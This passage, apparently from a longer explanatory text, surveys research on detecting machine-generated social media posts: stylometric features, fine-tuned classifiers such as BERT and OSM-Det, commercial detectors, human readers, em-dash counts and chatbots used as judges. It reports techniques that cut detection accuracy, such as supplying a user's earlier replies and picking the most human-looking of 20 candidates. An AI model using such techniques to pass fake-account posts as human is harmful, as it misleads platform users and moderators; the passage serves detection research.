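Researchers often report which features matter most in a random forest. The usual importance score adds up how much the splits on each feature improve the separation between human and machine posts, then scales the totals to sum to 1. A feature's score therefore depends on the other features. For example, hashtags might have an importance of 0.5, emojis 0.3 and word length 0.2. If a better prompt makes the machine's hashtags and emojis match those of people, the importance of word length rises to 1, even though the machine's words are the same length as before.

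Importance scores also don't show the direction of a difference, so a high score for toxicity does not reveal whether people or models write more toxic posts. When two features overlap, as word count and character count do, the importance is split between them and both can look minor. An alternative is ablation, which means removing some features, retraining the classifier and measuring the loss in accuracy. But removing an informative feature may barely reduce accuracy if another feature carries the same information.

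### Nine models imitating users of X, Bluesky and Reddit

Pagan and colleagues had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to real posts, imitating particular users. Eight were small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Apertus, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The ninth was Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, the team sampled 5,000 human replies from X, 9,840 from Reddit's r/politics forum and 1,180 from Bluesky. The first round of prompts included a persona, a description of the user's interests and style that GPT-4o wrote from the user's earlier replies.

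The main test of detectability used BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for classification. The team fine-tuned it on equal numbers of human and machine replies, then tested it on other replies. With persona prompts, its accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform. Base models were the hardest to detect, which fits earlier evidence that instruction tuning makes text more recognisable. The 70B model was no harder to detect than the small ones. Replies on X were harder to classify than those on Bluesky or Reddit.

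These conditions favoured the detector, because BERT had been trained on labelled replies from the same model and the same kind of prompt. The instruction to write one sentence may also have helped, since the paper describes no such limit on the human replies and length alone could identify some of them.

The team then tried to make the replies harder to detect by adding one technique at a time. For the last row of the table below, they started from each model's best combination of the other techniques.

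| Addition | Effect on BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Persona description | Almost none, sometimes a slight rise |
| Ten earlier replies by the user | Down 2–6 points |
| Related earlier posts by the user | Down a further 2–10 points |
| Fine-tuning on the platform's replies | Mixed, with a rise for several base models |
| Choosing the most human-looking of 20 candidates | Typically down 5–10 points |

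Examples of a user's writing worked better than a description of it. Fine-tuning was most useful for instruction-tuned models, which had been the easiest to detect. Without choosing among candidates, the best combinations cut detection accuracy by roughly 10 points compared with the persona prompt, leaving it at 75–85% for base models. Choosing among candidates brought the overall range to 70–80%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

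That choice came from a random forest that used only the style features. BERT was not involved, but its accuracy also fell, so it probably relies partly on the same features or on others that correlate with them.

The replies that were harder to detect were also less like what the user had written. Pagan and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts' meaning and is 1 when the representations point the same way. Median similarity fell from 0.34 with the persona prompt to 0.28 with the best combination on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. Choosing the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply raised similarity greatly but did not consistently make the text harder to detect.

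Pagan and colleagues see this as a basic trade-off between sounding human and keeping the meaning. It matters much more to a social scientist who wants to simulate a particular person than to someone running fake accounts, who only needs a plausible reply, and most posts have many.

### Which differences remained

When models were given persona prompts, hashtag and emoji counts were among the strongest signs that a post on X was machine-generated. On Bluesky and Reddit, the random forest relied more on word count, word length and word entropy. Toxicity ranked high on all three platforms. Tuned models rarely use certain obscenities, as noted earlier, so this is probably because people were ruder than the models.

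In the best combinations, average word length was the most important feature on every platform, while hashtags and emojis lost most of their importance. Toxicity remained among the most important features on X and Reddit but became less important on Bluesky. Pagan and colleagues suggest that the optimisation amplified differences in word length relative to other features. The importance scores can't show whether the gap in word length itself grew, because the score for word length would rise anyway once the hashtags and emojis were realistic.

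A second analysis used Empath, a tool that counts words in 194 categories such as "affection" and "politics". With persona prompts, all nine models differed significantly from people on at least 12 of the 20 categories that most often set machine replies apart on Reddit. The best combinations greatly reduced the number of differences. On X, only three models still differed, on seven categories in all. Machine and human replies still differed in positive emotion on Bluesky and X, and in negative emotion on Reddit.

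The comparison between platforms is less reliable. With persona prompts, Bluesky had the fewest significant differences and Reddit the most, which Pagan and colleagues attribute to how well models imitate each platform. But Reddit had more than eight times as many replies as Bluesky, and a gap of the same size is more likely to be significant in a larger sample.

### Features that survive a change of model or genre

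These methods have more to count in longer comments. *AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) examined 13,498 posts on social and political topics from r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The posts date from before the spread of language models. For each post, the study compared the most and least upvoted direct replies with one reply each from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

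One study extracted 301 linguistic features and 27 argument-quality scores, such as whether a comment justifies its claim or refers to other people in the discussion. The machine comments had a lower type-token ratio and more words associated with trust and anticipation. They also scored higher on explicit respect for others and on the expected impact of the argument, but lower on implicit respect. People referred to other participants more and expressed more negative emotion. The models' comments resembled one another much more than they resembled the human replies to the same post.

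Logistic regression separated the two groups with 98.9% accuracy from the linguistic features alone and 99.3% with both sets. These results cover three old models and a single prompt. The linguistic classifier reached an F1 of 0.88 when Dönmez and colleagues trained and tested it on r/ChangeMyView comments from the MAGE benchmark, and 0.76 on Yelp reviews. They suggest that the MAGE texts are harder because each model continued the first 30 words of a human comment, which gave it a style to follow.

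Type-token ratios should also be compared with care, because longer texts repeat words like "the" and "is" more often, which lowers the ratio whoever writes them. In one pair of comments that Dönmez and colleagues print, the human's ratio is 0.81 and GPT-3.5's is 0.49, but the human comment is much shorter. A fair comparison needs texts of equal length or a measure that corrects for length.

A later study by some of the same researchers tested how well such features work on new kinds of text and new models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) applied a linear SVM with 284 features to an extended version of MAGE, which covers 30 models and ten kinds of text. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and machine text, was 0.83 when the classifier was trained and tested on the whole mixture. It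 was 0.81 on four new kinds of text by two new models, GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Results varied widely by genre around that average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, macro F1 was 0.99 on news articles and 0.82 on film reviews, but 0.44 on dialogue, the most conversational of the four genres. AUROC on dialogue was 0.76, so the scores still partly separated human from machine text, but the threshold from the other genres worked poorly.

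Lexical richness was the only feature group whose removal clearly hurt performance almost everywhere. Without it, macro F1 on the new models and genres fell from 0.81 to 0.58. When El Attar and colleagues held out one model family at a time, removing lexical richness lowered performance by 3 to 18 points. Removing part-of-speech counts lowered it by 1 or 2 points, and removing all 36 emotion features by at most 0.2. Pagan and colleagues found that emotional tone differs between people and models, but this difference may add very little once a classifier has the other features.

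On the new genres, the three measures of lexical richness alone achieved a macro F1 of 0.89, higher than all 284 features together. Many of the other features had evidently caused the classifier to overfit its training data.

The three measures are the type-token ratio, the share of words that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, and the number of words in a text that occur only once in the data split. The last one is a problem for checking a single post because it depends on all the other texts in the collection. It also changes with the collection's size, since a word that is unique among the roughly 60,000 test texts may not be unique among the 343,000 training texts. The ablation removed all three measures together, so it does not show how much of the result depends on this one.

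Studies also disagree on the direction of the difference. Dönmez and colleagues found a less varied vocabulary in machine text, while Shan and colleagues, with newer models, found a more varied one, so it would be unwise to treat repetitive wording as a general sign of machine text.

The clearest warning for social media is that a detector can fail on the forum it was trained for when the machine comments come from different models. El Attar and colleagues found this in a smaller experiment with two sets of comments from r/ChangeMyView. A classifier trained on MAGE's comments from all 30 models was right only 48% of the time on the comments that Dönmez and colleagues had studied, and it caught 26% of the machine comments. When both sets included only OpenAI and Llama models, accuracy was 85% and the classifier caught 90% of the machine comments. The prompts differed between the two sets in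 both tests, so the mix of models seems to have mattered more than the prompts.

### Dashes and favourite words

Readers who suspect that someone used ChatGPT tend to look for the em dash, the long dash that separates parts of a sentence, rather than calculate a type-token ratio. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) explains that standard keyboards have no key for it. People therefore need a shortcut, a menu or autocorrect to type one, while a model can produce it as easily as any other token.

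Some people do type em dashes themselves. 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* describes how a Reddit user accused Bryan Vance, who writes his newsletter himself, of using ChatGPT. The user cited dashes that were supposedly "not possible to replicate on a normal keyboard". But iPhones have been able to turn two hyphens into an em dash automatically since 2017, as a commenter notes in the discussion of tkgally's *Hacker News em dash user leaderboard pre-ChatGPT*.

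Another commenter there counted em dashes in the forum's public data. About 0.85% of comments contained one in 2022, nearly all of them posted before ChatGPT's release, and 1.37% did in the first part of 2025. If people's own use stayed at the 2022 level, they wrote about 62% (0.85/1.37) of the 2025 comments with a dash. The real share could be higher because some of the increase came from people discussing the em dash itself, or lower because some human writers may have dropped it to avoid suspicion.

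The em dash has become more common in other kinds of writing. Brewster (2026), in *AI-Generated Substacks?*, counted about one per 1,000 words in top Substack newsletters before ChatGPT and nearly five in 2026. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* reports an increase in US congressional press releases, and *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports one in medical preprints. These increases are good evidence that how people produce text has changed, but they don't identify the author of any one post.

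Em dashes are also a better sign of machine-generated text for some models than for others. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 used 1.4 and two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17. In a follow-up where the prompt banned em dashes, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none, but GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words.

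Even at GPT-4.1's rate, only about one in five 20-word comments would contain a dash. At GPT-5.4's rate, about one in 36 would. A missing dash is therefore almost no evidence that a human wrote the comment.

Words typical of AI text have the same weaknesses. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* tracks 27 words on English web pages, including "delve", "tapestry" and "underscore", and ordinary ones such as "key" and "significant". Their combined frequency rose from 12 uses per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 28 in the second half of 2025, then fell to 26 in early 2026, when em dashes were still becoming more common. The dip is small, and the data can't show whether newer models use these words less or people have started removing them.

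A feature that suggests AI authorship can later suggest the opposite. In early 2025, a study of expert readers listed an absence of dashes, along with perfect grammar, as characteristic of AI text. Anyone who relied on the absence of dashes would have misjudged much of GPT-4.1's output, which often contains them.

### How well readers do

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine people judged English non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words, half of them written by GPT-4o. Five of the people often used language models for writing and editing. The other four never used them, or used them only for other tasks.

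*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) showed readers a human text and a machine text and asked which was which. One group got feedback on their answers and another did not. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of earlier research, includes an experiment in which people judged whether a conversation partner was a chatbot. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) asked people to rate how likely social media posts were to be AI-generated.

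The table gives all their results as accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. The figures for Russell and colleagues average the accuracy on human and machine articles. The social media study reported sensitivity (d′), the distance in standard deviations between people's average impressions of human and machine posts. The table converts its values of 0.87 and 2.83 to the accuracy of a reader who favours neither answer.

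| Study | Readers or task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Little or no use of language models for writing | 52% |
| Russell and colleagues | Frequent use for writing | 94% |
| *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* | Pairs of texts, no feedback | 55% |
| *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* | Pairs of texts, with feedback | 65% |
| *Is it Cake or is it AI?* | Conversation, no warning about chatbots | 52% |
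| *Is it Cake or is it AI?* | Conversation, with a warning | 85% |
| *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* | Social media posts, text only | About 67% |
| *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* | Social media posts with images | About 92% |

Experience made the largest difference. The frequent users caught 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged 4% of the human ones. The others caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged 51.7%, yet were confident in their answers. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than models. The frequent users knew which words models overused, and also looked at sentence patterns, quotations and originality.

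Feedback seems to give readers some of the same experience. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* found that several people without feedback were consistently wrong, which suggests that they could tell the two kinds of text apart but mistook each for the other. This pattern disappeared with feedback.

An experienced reader can fail to recognize machine-written text when the model changes. Across five rounds with different models and attempts to disguise the text, a majority vote of the five frequent users misjudged only one of 300 articles. But one of the five, who had caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles, caught 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro and none when the prompt told o1-pro to write more like a person. This reader had relied on contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Informality is an even less useful sign on social media, where a model will write casually if prompted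 to.

Readers' accuracy also depends on the task. In the chatbot experiment, a warning raised accuracy from 52% to 85%, but people scrolling through replies usually get no warning. In most reader studies, participants know that some texts are machine-generated, and some studies add an incentive, such as the cash bonus for the most accurate readers in *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of tweets. Participants in the social media study also leaned towards answering "human", so their actual accuracy on text-only posts was probably below 67%.

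Text length probably explains part of the gap between that figure and the 94% for experienced readers, though the two studies also used different readers and texts. The readers in Russell and colleagues' study could compare several quotations in an article, notice that every expert spoke the same way, and spot the word "testament" in the conclusion. A ten-word reply has no quotations or conclusion, and often no unusual words. Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts.

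## Training a classifier and testing it across platforms and genres

Trained classifiers, such as the BERT model that Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned, can use patterns that researchers haven't specified. On texts like those in their training data, they usually beat both perplexity scores and hand-counted features. On other texts, their accuracy depends heavily on how researchers built the training set. A classifier can learn to rely on any accidental difference between the human and machine texts in that set, such as the digits in the Kazakh data.

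### Collecting the human half

Posts are safest to label as human if they were written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) takes its human posts from six collections dating from before 2022, and *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from 2018 to 2021. A few bots were already posting then, but they were too rare to have much effect on the labels.

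If the human posts in a training set date from 2020 and the machine-generated texts discuss the events of 2026, a classifier can separate the two by date, using cues such as mentions of lockdowns and the slang of 2020. Researchers can avoid this by basing each machine-generated text on one of the human posts, but the classifier still gets no examples of how people write now.

### Making the machine half

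Researchers can produce the machine texts in several ways, each of which can lead the classifier to learn a shortcut. The table shows invented results for a human post that reads "@dan that movie was so mid" and ends with a link.

| Method | Possible machine text | Shortcut it may teach |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a human post | "The film was really quite mediocre." | Posts with mentions and links are human |
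| Write from a topic | "Just watched a new movie tonight and honestly it could have been better! #MovieNight" | Long posts and stock topics are machine-generated |
| Reply in context | "Totally agree, the second half really dragged." | Texts that answer a question directly are machine-generated |
| Collect posts from known bots | "Ten movies to stream this weekend", followed by a link | Links and the bots' favourite subjects are machine-generated |

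Links suggest a human author in the first row and a machine in the last. A classifier that relied on them could therefore fail badly if trained on one kind of data and used on the other.

Macko and colleagues tested three ways of generating machine posts on a small sample. Giving a model ten human posts and asking for a similar one confused some models and left no human post to pair with each machine post. Asking for a post that contained the two longest words of a human post produced text too different from the original. Paraphrasing the human post once produced text too similar to it. The researchers settled on three rounds of paraphrasing, in which the model rewrites its own previous version. Word overlap with the human post, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.44 after one round to 0.21 after three.

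Sun and colleagues generated text in two ways for each platform. For Quora and Reddit, models either answered the original question or polished a human answer. For the blogging site Medium, models either polished an article or wrote a new one from its title and a summary. The researchers prompted the models to go well beyond corrections when polishing, for example by making the tone friendlier and emphasizing key points more, but the human author still supplied the ideas.

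Collecting posts from real bots avoids artificial prompts, but the labels are less certain. According to Macko and colleagues, human annotators decided which accounts in the SAID dataset were bots, and the dataset doesn't record which model wrote each text. A classifier trained on it may reproduce some of the annotators' mistakes.

### Matching length and topic

Length is the easiest shortcut to overlook. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes a fake-news classifier trained on fake articles that averaged 117 words and real ones that averaged 35. When the researchers tested it on articles of 160 to 170 words, it labelled nearly all of them fake. They infer that the classifier had mostly learned to measure length.

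Models also differ in whether they write more or less than people. In *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that includes film reviews, some models wrote more and others wrote less. Macko and colleagues limited each paraphrase to ten tokens more than its source, yet human posts in the final dataset averaged 13 words, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's averaged 21 and Gemini's averaged 71. They used Gemini's posts only for testing, partly because of their length.

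A length-matched test can show whether a classifier depends on the difference in length between human and AI texts. In *StoryScope* (2026), a study of fiction, the median human story had 4,973 words and the median AI story 3,355. The researchers reran the same classifier on a subset in which the two medians were nearly equal. Macro F1 was 93.2% both times, so the classifier evidently did not need the difference in length.

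The more thorough solution is to match the human and machine texts from the start. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) does this with what it calls mirror prompts. For a 60-word, two-star restaurant review, a model is prompted to write a two-star review of the same restaurant in about 60 words. For an essay, the model suggests a title for the human text, then writes a new essay with that title. *DAMAGE* (2025), which studies tools that disguise AI text, uses the same method. Social media posts would need more matching than this, because a human reply may contain two mentions, an emoji and half a sentence.

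### Removing giveaways

Some machine-generated texts contain obvious signs of their origin. Emi and Spero deleted openings such as "Sure! Here is an essay" so that the classifier wouldn't learn to rely on them alone. Macko and colleagues found phrases like "as an AI model" in about 1% of their data and removed those texts before their experiments. Sun and colleagues deleted long runs of repeated numbers and symbols that Llama models sometimes produced instead of finishing an answer.

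Invisible formatting differences can distort a classifier's test results more than visible ones. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) examined ten sets of scientific texts from public benchmarks. In one set, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine abstracts. The human abstracts kept the line breaks and spacing of their source files, while the machine abstracts came straight from a model as one clean block. A rule that labeled texts with a double space as human and the rest as machine-generated would have been 99% accurate.

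To find out whether existing detectors used such clues, they gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks and punctuation style of the human ones without changing a word. As a control, they made the same kind of edit in the machine style. On three sets of abstracts, the human formatting reversed 42–58% of a widely used ChatGPT detector's correct decisions, after subtracting the reversals in the control. It barely affected another detector, RADAR, on average.

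Whether a model can use the formatting clue also depends on its tokenizer. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and double spaces, but the one for DeBERTa, a similar model, discards them. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both on the abstracts, RoBERTa's macro F1 was above 0.99, while DeBERTa's was 0.69 to 0.77 because it couldn't use the clue. RoBERTa then averaged 0.333 on four benchmarks without the clue, which is the score for giving every text in a balanced test the same label. Training it on text with uniform formatting raised that average to 0.652.

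These were scientific abstracts, but scraped posts have similar problems. A platform may shorten links or replace an ampersand with a code, and a model's output will have neither, so the human and machine text need the same cleaning. The cleaning should not remove too much, though. Emi and Spero removed emojis from their benchmark so that detectors would have to rely on the wording, but an emoji may be a large part of the evidence in a six-word comment.

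### Fine-tuning an encoder

Most trained classifiers start from an encoder, a language model that reads a whole text at once and represents it as a list of numbers, *h*. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, and so is Longformer, which can read longer texts. Researchers add a small layer that turns those numbers into the probability that the text is machine-generated:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

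The weights *w* and the constant *b* start at nearly arbitrary values. For each labelled text in a batch, the software computes a loss, which is $-\log p$ if a machine wrote the text and $-\log(1-p)$ if a person did. It then adjusts the new layer and the encoder slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. If a person wrote "that movie was so mid" and the classifier gives the comment a 90% chance of being machine-generated, the loss is 2.30. If the classifier gives it a 0.1% chance, the loss is 0.001 and the text has almost no effect on training.

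Sun and colleagues used 70% of their data for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for the final test. They assigned texts at random, which can put a human post in the training set and a model's polished copy of it in the test set. Keeping related texts in the same set is easy and sensible, but it may not change the result much. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy kept near-duplicates in the same set, macro F1 fell by only about 0.005.

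Harder tests use text from a platform, topic or generator that was left out of training. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) argues that many detectors learn to recognise particular collections of text instead of machine authorship. A random split can't reveal this, because the training and test texts come from the same collections.

### MultiSocial

MultiSocial is the broadest test of trained detectors on short posts. It has 472,097 texts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Discord, WhatsApp and Gab, a network known for vulgarity and hate speech. Humans wrote roughly 58,000 of the texts, and seven models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini and Mistral 7B, produced the rest by paraphrasing them. The models are now old, and several were weak even in 2024.

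Macko and colleagues compared seven models fine-tuned on this data, five token-probability methods and five detectors that other researchers had trained on different data. They also tested all 17 on news articles. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC for each group.

| Detectors | MultiSocial posts | News by generators used in training | News by a new generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on MultiSocial | 0.95–0.98 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.65–0.89 |
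| Token-probability methods | 0.72–0.75 | 0.63–0.83 | 0.68–0.92 |
| Trained on other data | 0.35–0.76 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.52–0.70 |

On posts, even the weakest fine-tuned detector was far better than the best detector that wasn't fine-tuned. With thresholds set on the training data for a 5% false positive rate, the best fine-tuned detector also had a much higher macro F1 (0.87) than Fast-DetectGPT (0.36), the best of those that weren't fine-tuned.

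Fine-tuned detectors lost their advantage when both the genre and the generator changed. On news articles by Llama 2 70B, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.92 and Binoculars 0.90, while the best fine-tuned detector reached 0.89. A new generator hurts token-probability methods less than fine-tuned detectors, and token-probability methods work much better on long articles than on 13-word posts.

When trained on all the available training languages, the fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.90 in every language, including four absent from training. Detectors trained on a single language transferred less well. Those trained only on English Telegram posts averaged 0.73 on Chinese ones, and replacing two-thirds of the English posts with Spanish and Russian ones raised this to 0.86.

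To test transfer between platforms, Macko and colleagues trained the seven models on English and Spanish posts from one platform at a time. The table shows the average AUROC. The last row is for models trained on about the same total number of posts, drawn from all five platforms.

| Trained on | Discord | Gab | Telegram | Twitter | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
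| Gab | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Telegram | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Twitter | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| WhatsApp | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| All five | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Telegram was the best single source of training data, and it did as well as the mixture of sources. Macko and colleagues suggest that its posts vary more in length and form. Gab was the hardest platform to classify, and they speculate that its abusive language may be the reason.

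Every detector did well on Discord, even though its messages are the shortest in the dataset, with a median of nine words, and shorter texts should be harder to classify. Detectors trained on Discord did worst on other platforms. Length could explain both results. A paraphrase may run ten tokens longer than its source, which can double a nine-word message, so length would be a strong clue on Discord and a weaker one on Twitter, where the median is 18 words. Macko and colleagues saw no clear effect of length across platforms, but they did not run a length-matched test, which could settle the question.

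All the machine posts in MultiSocial are paraphrases of human ones. A classifier that performs well on them may not perform well on posts that a model generated from a topic or in reply to someone.

### AIGTBench and OSM-Det

Sun and colleagues worked with longer texts. Their training collection, AIGTBench, combines public datasets with their own material from Medium, Quora and Reddit. It covers 12 models, mostly from the GPT and Llama families, and has about 29 million machine-generated and 14 million human samples, apparently counted in sentences.

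Sun and colleagues compared 14 detectors on the test portion of AIGTBench. Token-probability methods that used GPT-2 to measure predictability were 62–73% accurate. The commercial detector GPTZero reached 93.3% without any training on AIGTBench. The most accurate detector, at 97.9%, was OSM-Det, a Longformer encoder that they fine-tuned on AIGTBench. GPT-2 is a weak choice for measuring predictability, so the comparison probably exaggerates how far behind the token-probability methods were.

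OSM-Det's accuracy was 99.5% on Medium, 99.9% on Quora and 98.4% on Reddit. It also wrongly flagged 1.82%, 1.36% and 1.70% of human texts from those platforms. These two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. An accuracy of 99.9% allows about one error in a thousand, so unless the false-positive rate came from a different sample, people wrote at most about a tenth of the Quora test texts. The false-positive rates are more useful than the accuracy figures to anyone who might act on a flag.

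The most informative experiment removed the social media texts from training. Accuracy fell only to 97.5% on Medium, but to 68.4% on Quora and 63.1% on Reddit. The classifier still had millions of training examples, largely academic writing, news and answers to instructions. Medium articles resemble some of that material, but Reddit comments apparently do not.

New generators seemed to cause less trouble. When nine models absent from AIGTBench polished 5,000 texts, OSM-Det's accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 99.9%. These tests probably contained only machine text. Without human texts to flag by mistake, precision is 1 and accuracy equals recall, so an accuracy of 98.6% gives an F1 of 0.993. These are exactly the figures for DeepSeek-V3, and most of the other models' figures fit the same pattern. The experiment therefore shows that OSM-Det recognised polished text from new models, but it adds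 no evidence about false positives. It also used the same prompt as in training.

Sun and colleagues then ran OSM-Det on SM-D, their collection of 2.4 million posts from January 2022 to October 2024. They left out posts under 150 characters because accuracy on those was only about 94%. The share of posts flagged as machine-generated rose from 1.8% to 37.0% on Medium. On Quora it rose from 2.1% to a peak of 39.0% in August 2023, then fell to about 20% by the end of the data. On Reddit, where the data stop in July 2024, it rose from 1.3% to 2.5%, not far above the false-positive rate. These shares include human posts that a model polished, since the training data counted polished text as machine-generated.

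### Accuracy by genre

The table below covers the genres for which training and test conditions are reasonably similar. In every row, the human texts predate 2022 and the machine texts are based on matching human texts. The middle column gives results for a detector whose training included that genre, and the last column gives results when it did not. The Twitter row averages seven detectors on English and Spanish posts, and its last column gives the range for training on one other platform. The review row covers Amazon reviews in Chinese, French, German and Spanish.

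| Genre and study | Genre in training | Genre not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Microblog posts: Twitter (Macko and colleagues) | AUROC 0.98 | AUROC 0.82–0.95 |
| Forum answers: Quora (Sun and colleagues) | Accuracy 99.9% | Accuracy 68.4% |
| Forum comments: Reddit (Sun and colleagues) | Accuracy 98.4% | Accuracy 63.1% |
| Product reviews: Amazon (Emi and Spero) | Accuracy 98.8–99.7% | Not tested |
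| Long blog posts: Medium (Sun and colleagues) | Accuracy 99.5% | Accuracy 97.5% |

The scores in the middle column are high for every genre, but the genres can't reliably be ranked by them. An AUROC of 0.98 is not equivalent to an accuracy of 98%, and the review result comes from a company testing its own product. The right-hand column is closer to what someone can expect when applying a downloaded detector to a new platform.

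None of these tests used the models of late 2026. The rows also leave out the shortest forum comments, although the Twitter row includes three-word posts.

### How commercial classifiers differ

A commercial detector has to handle any text its customers paste into it, and a wrong accusation harms the company more than a missed machine text. Emi and Spero, who developed Pangram's classifier, found that training it on more random samples did not make it reliable enough. Performance levelled off at around 40,000 texts per genre, and accuracy did not get above 98% even with a million texts in total.

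The loss function explains why. Once a classifier gives most human texts a machine probability near zero, another million similar texts produce almost no loss and teach it almost nothing. The useful examples are the rare human texts that it gets wrong. Emi and Spero find them by a procedure called hard-negative mining, where "negative" means human:

1. Train a first classifier on human texts and their mirrors.
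2. Run it on a pool of millions of other human texts.
3. Sample the ones it wrongly flags, up to 10,000 for each genre.
4. Generate a mirror of each, add both versions to the training set and retrain.
5. Repeat until the classifier stops improving.

The mirrors, machine-written copies of the wrongly flagged human texts, are essential to the method. If the researchers added only the human texts, the classifier could learn that bland product reviews are always human-written. With a machine-written copy of each review, the classifier has to find a difference between the two.

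Emi and Spero measured the effect on about four million held-out human texts. The false-positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% across all genres, from 1.81% to 0.02% on reviews, and from 2.52% to 0.009% on questions and answers. For email, which they left out of training, their report gives a rate of 0.00% in one place and 0.8% in another, and the higher figure seems safer to rely on. The held-out reviews came from the same sources as the training reviews, so the rate on a new platform could be well above 0.02%.

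In Pangram's own 2024 comparison of 1,976 documents, its detector was 99% accurate. Its commercial rival GPTZero missed 10% of machine texts and wrongly flagged about 2% of human ones, while another, Originality.ai, mainly made the opposite error, wrongly flagging 9% of human texts. GPTZero also had a "mixed" category, so its output was not always a clear yes or no. All three products have changed since, and the benchmark excluded machine texts under 50 words, which would rule out most replies on social media.

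### Asking a language model who wrote a text

People can also ask a chatbot whether a machine wrote a text instead of training a classifier, but this used to work very badly. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from three periods, each as both generator and detector. They took 1,000 human texts from a public benchmark and had every model write 1,000 texts, typically 150 to 300 words long, from matching prompts. The prompts required plain prose without headings or lists, which removed an easy clue. Every model then judged all the texts and explained its answers.

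The table shows average F1 for each period of detector and generator, and how often the detectors called human text machine-generated.

| Detector models | Text by 2023 to early 2024 models | Text by 2024–25 models | Text by 2026 models | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.6% |

The oldest models labeled most texts human, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Those from 2024–25 caught more machine text but wrongly flagged over a third of human texts. The 2026 models did much better on both measures, with average F1 scores from 0.82 to 0.99. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest. Text from the 2026 generators was somewhat harder to identify, and Claude Opus 4.7's was the hardest.

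Yuan and colleagues found that models were not consistently better at detecting their own text. Four models detected their own text significantly better than text from other models of the same period, and three detected it significantly worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best detector overall, had its lowest score on its own text.

The 2026 results are good, but they may not carry over to social media. The same approach did no better than chance on Zhou and Zhan's disaster posts, which were much shorter and came from a fine-tuned generator. The human texts in the newer study were also public before the 2026 models appeared, so some of those models may have been trained on them.

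A model that answers only "human" or "machine" also gives a moderator no threshold to adjust. If it wrongly flags 3.6% of human comments, the moderator can't reduce that rate to 1% by accepting lower recall, as they could with a classifier that outputs a score.

The models' explanations are less informative than they appear. Mixtral's explanations mentioned coherence or smooth transitions in 83% of cases where it correctly identified machine text, and in 86% of cases where it mistook machine text for human. DeepSeek-V3's explanation listed the detail and coherence of one GPT-3.5 text as signs of a human author, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's listed the same text's predictable transitions and even tone as signs of a machine. A model may also generate its reasons after it has reached an answer, so a persuasive explanation is poor grounds for accusing someone of posting machine-generated text.

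## Detecting machine-generated Chinese posts and comments

In MultiSocial, detectors trained only on English posts transferred poorly to Chinese ones. A detector for Chinese platforms, such as the microblogging site Weibo or the lifestyle-tips site RedNote (Xiaohongshu), therefore needs Chinese training data. Its stylometric features also need to change because words, punctuation and typos work differently in Chinese.

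### Words, characters and typing habits

Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program called a segmenter must split the text before a detector can count words. Different segmenters sometimes split the same text differently. The table shows two ways to split the comment 这电影真的一般般吧, which means roughly "this film is honestly pretty average".

| Division | Words | Characters per word |
|---|---|---|
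| 这 / 电影 / 真的 / 一般般 / 吧 | 5 | 1.8 |
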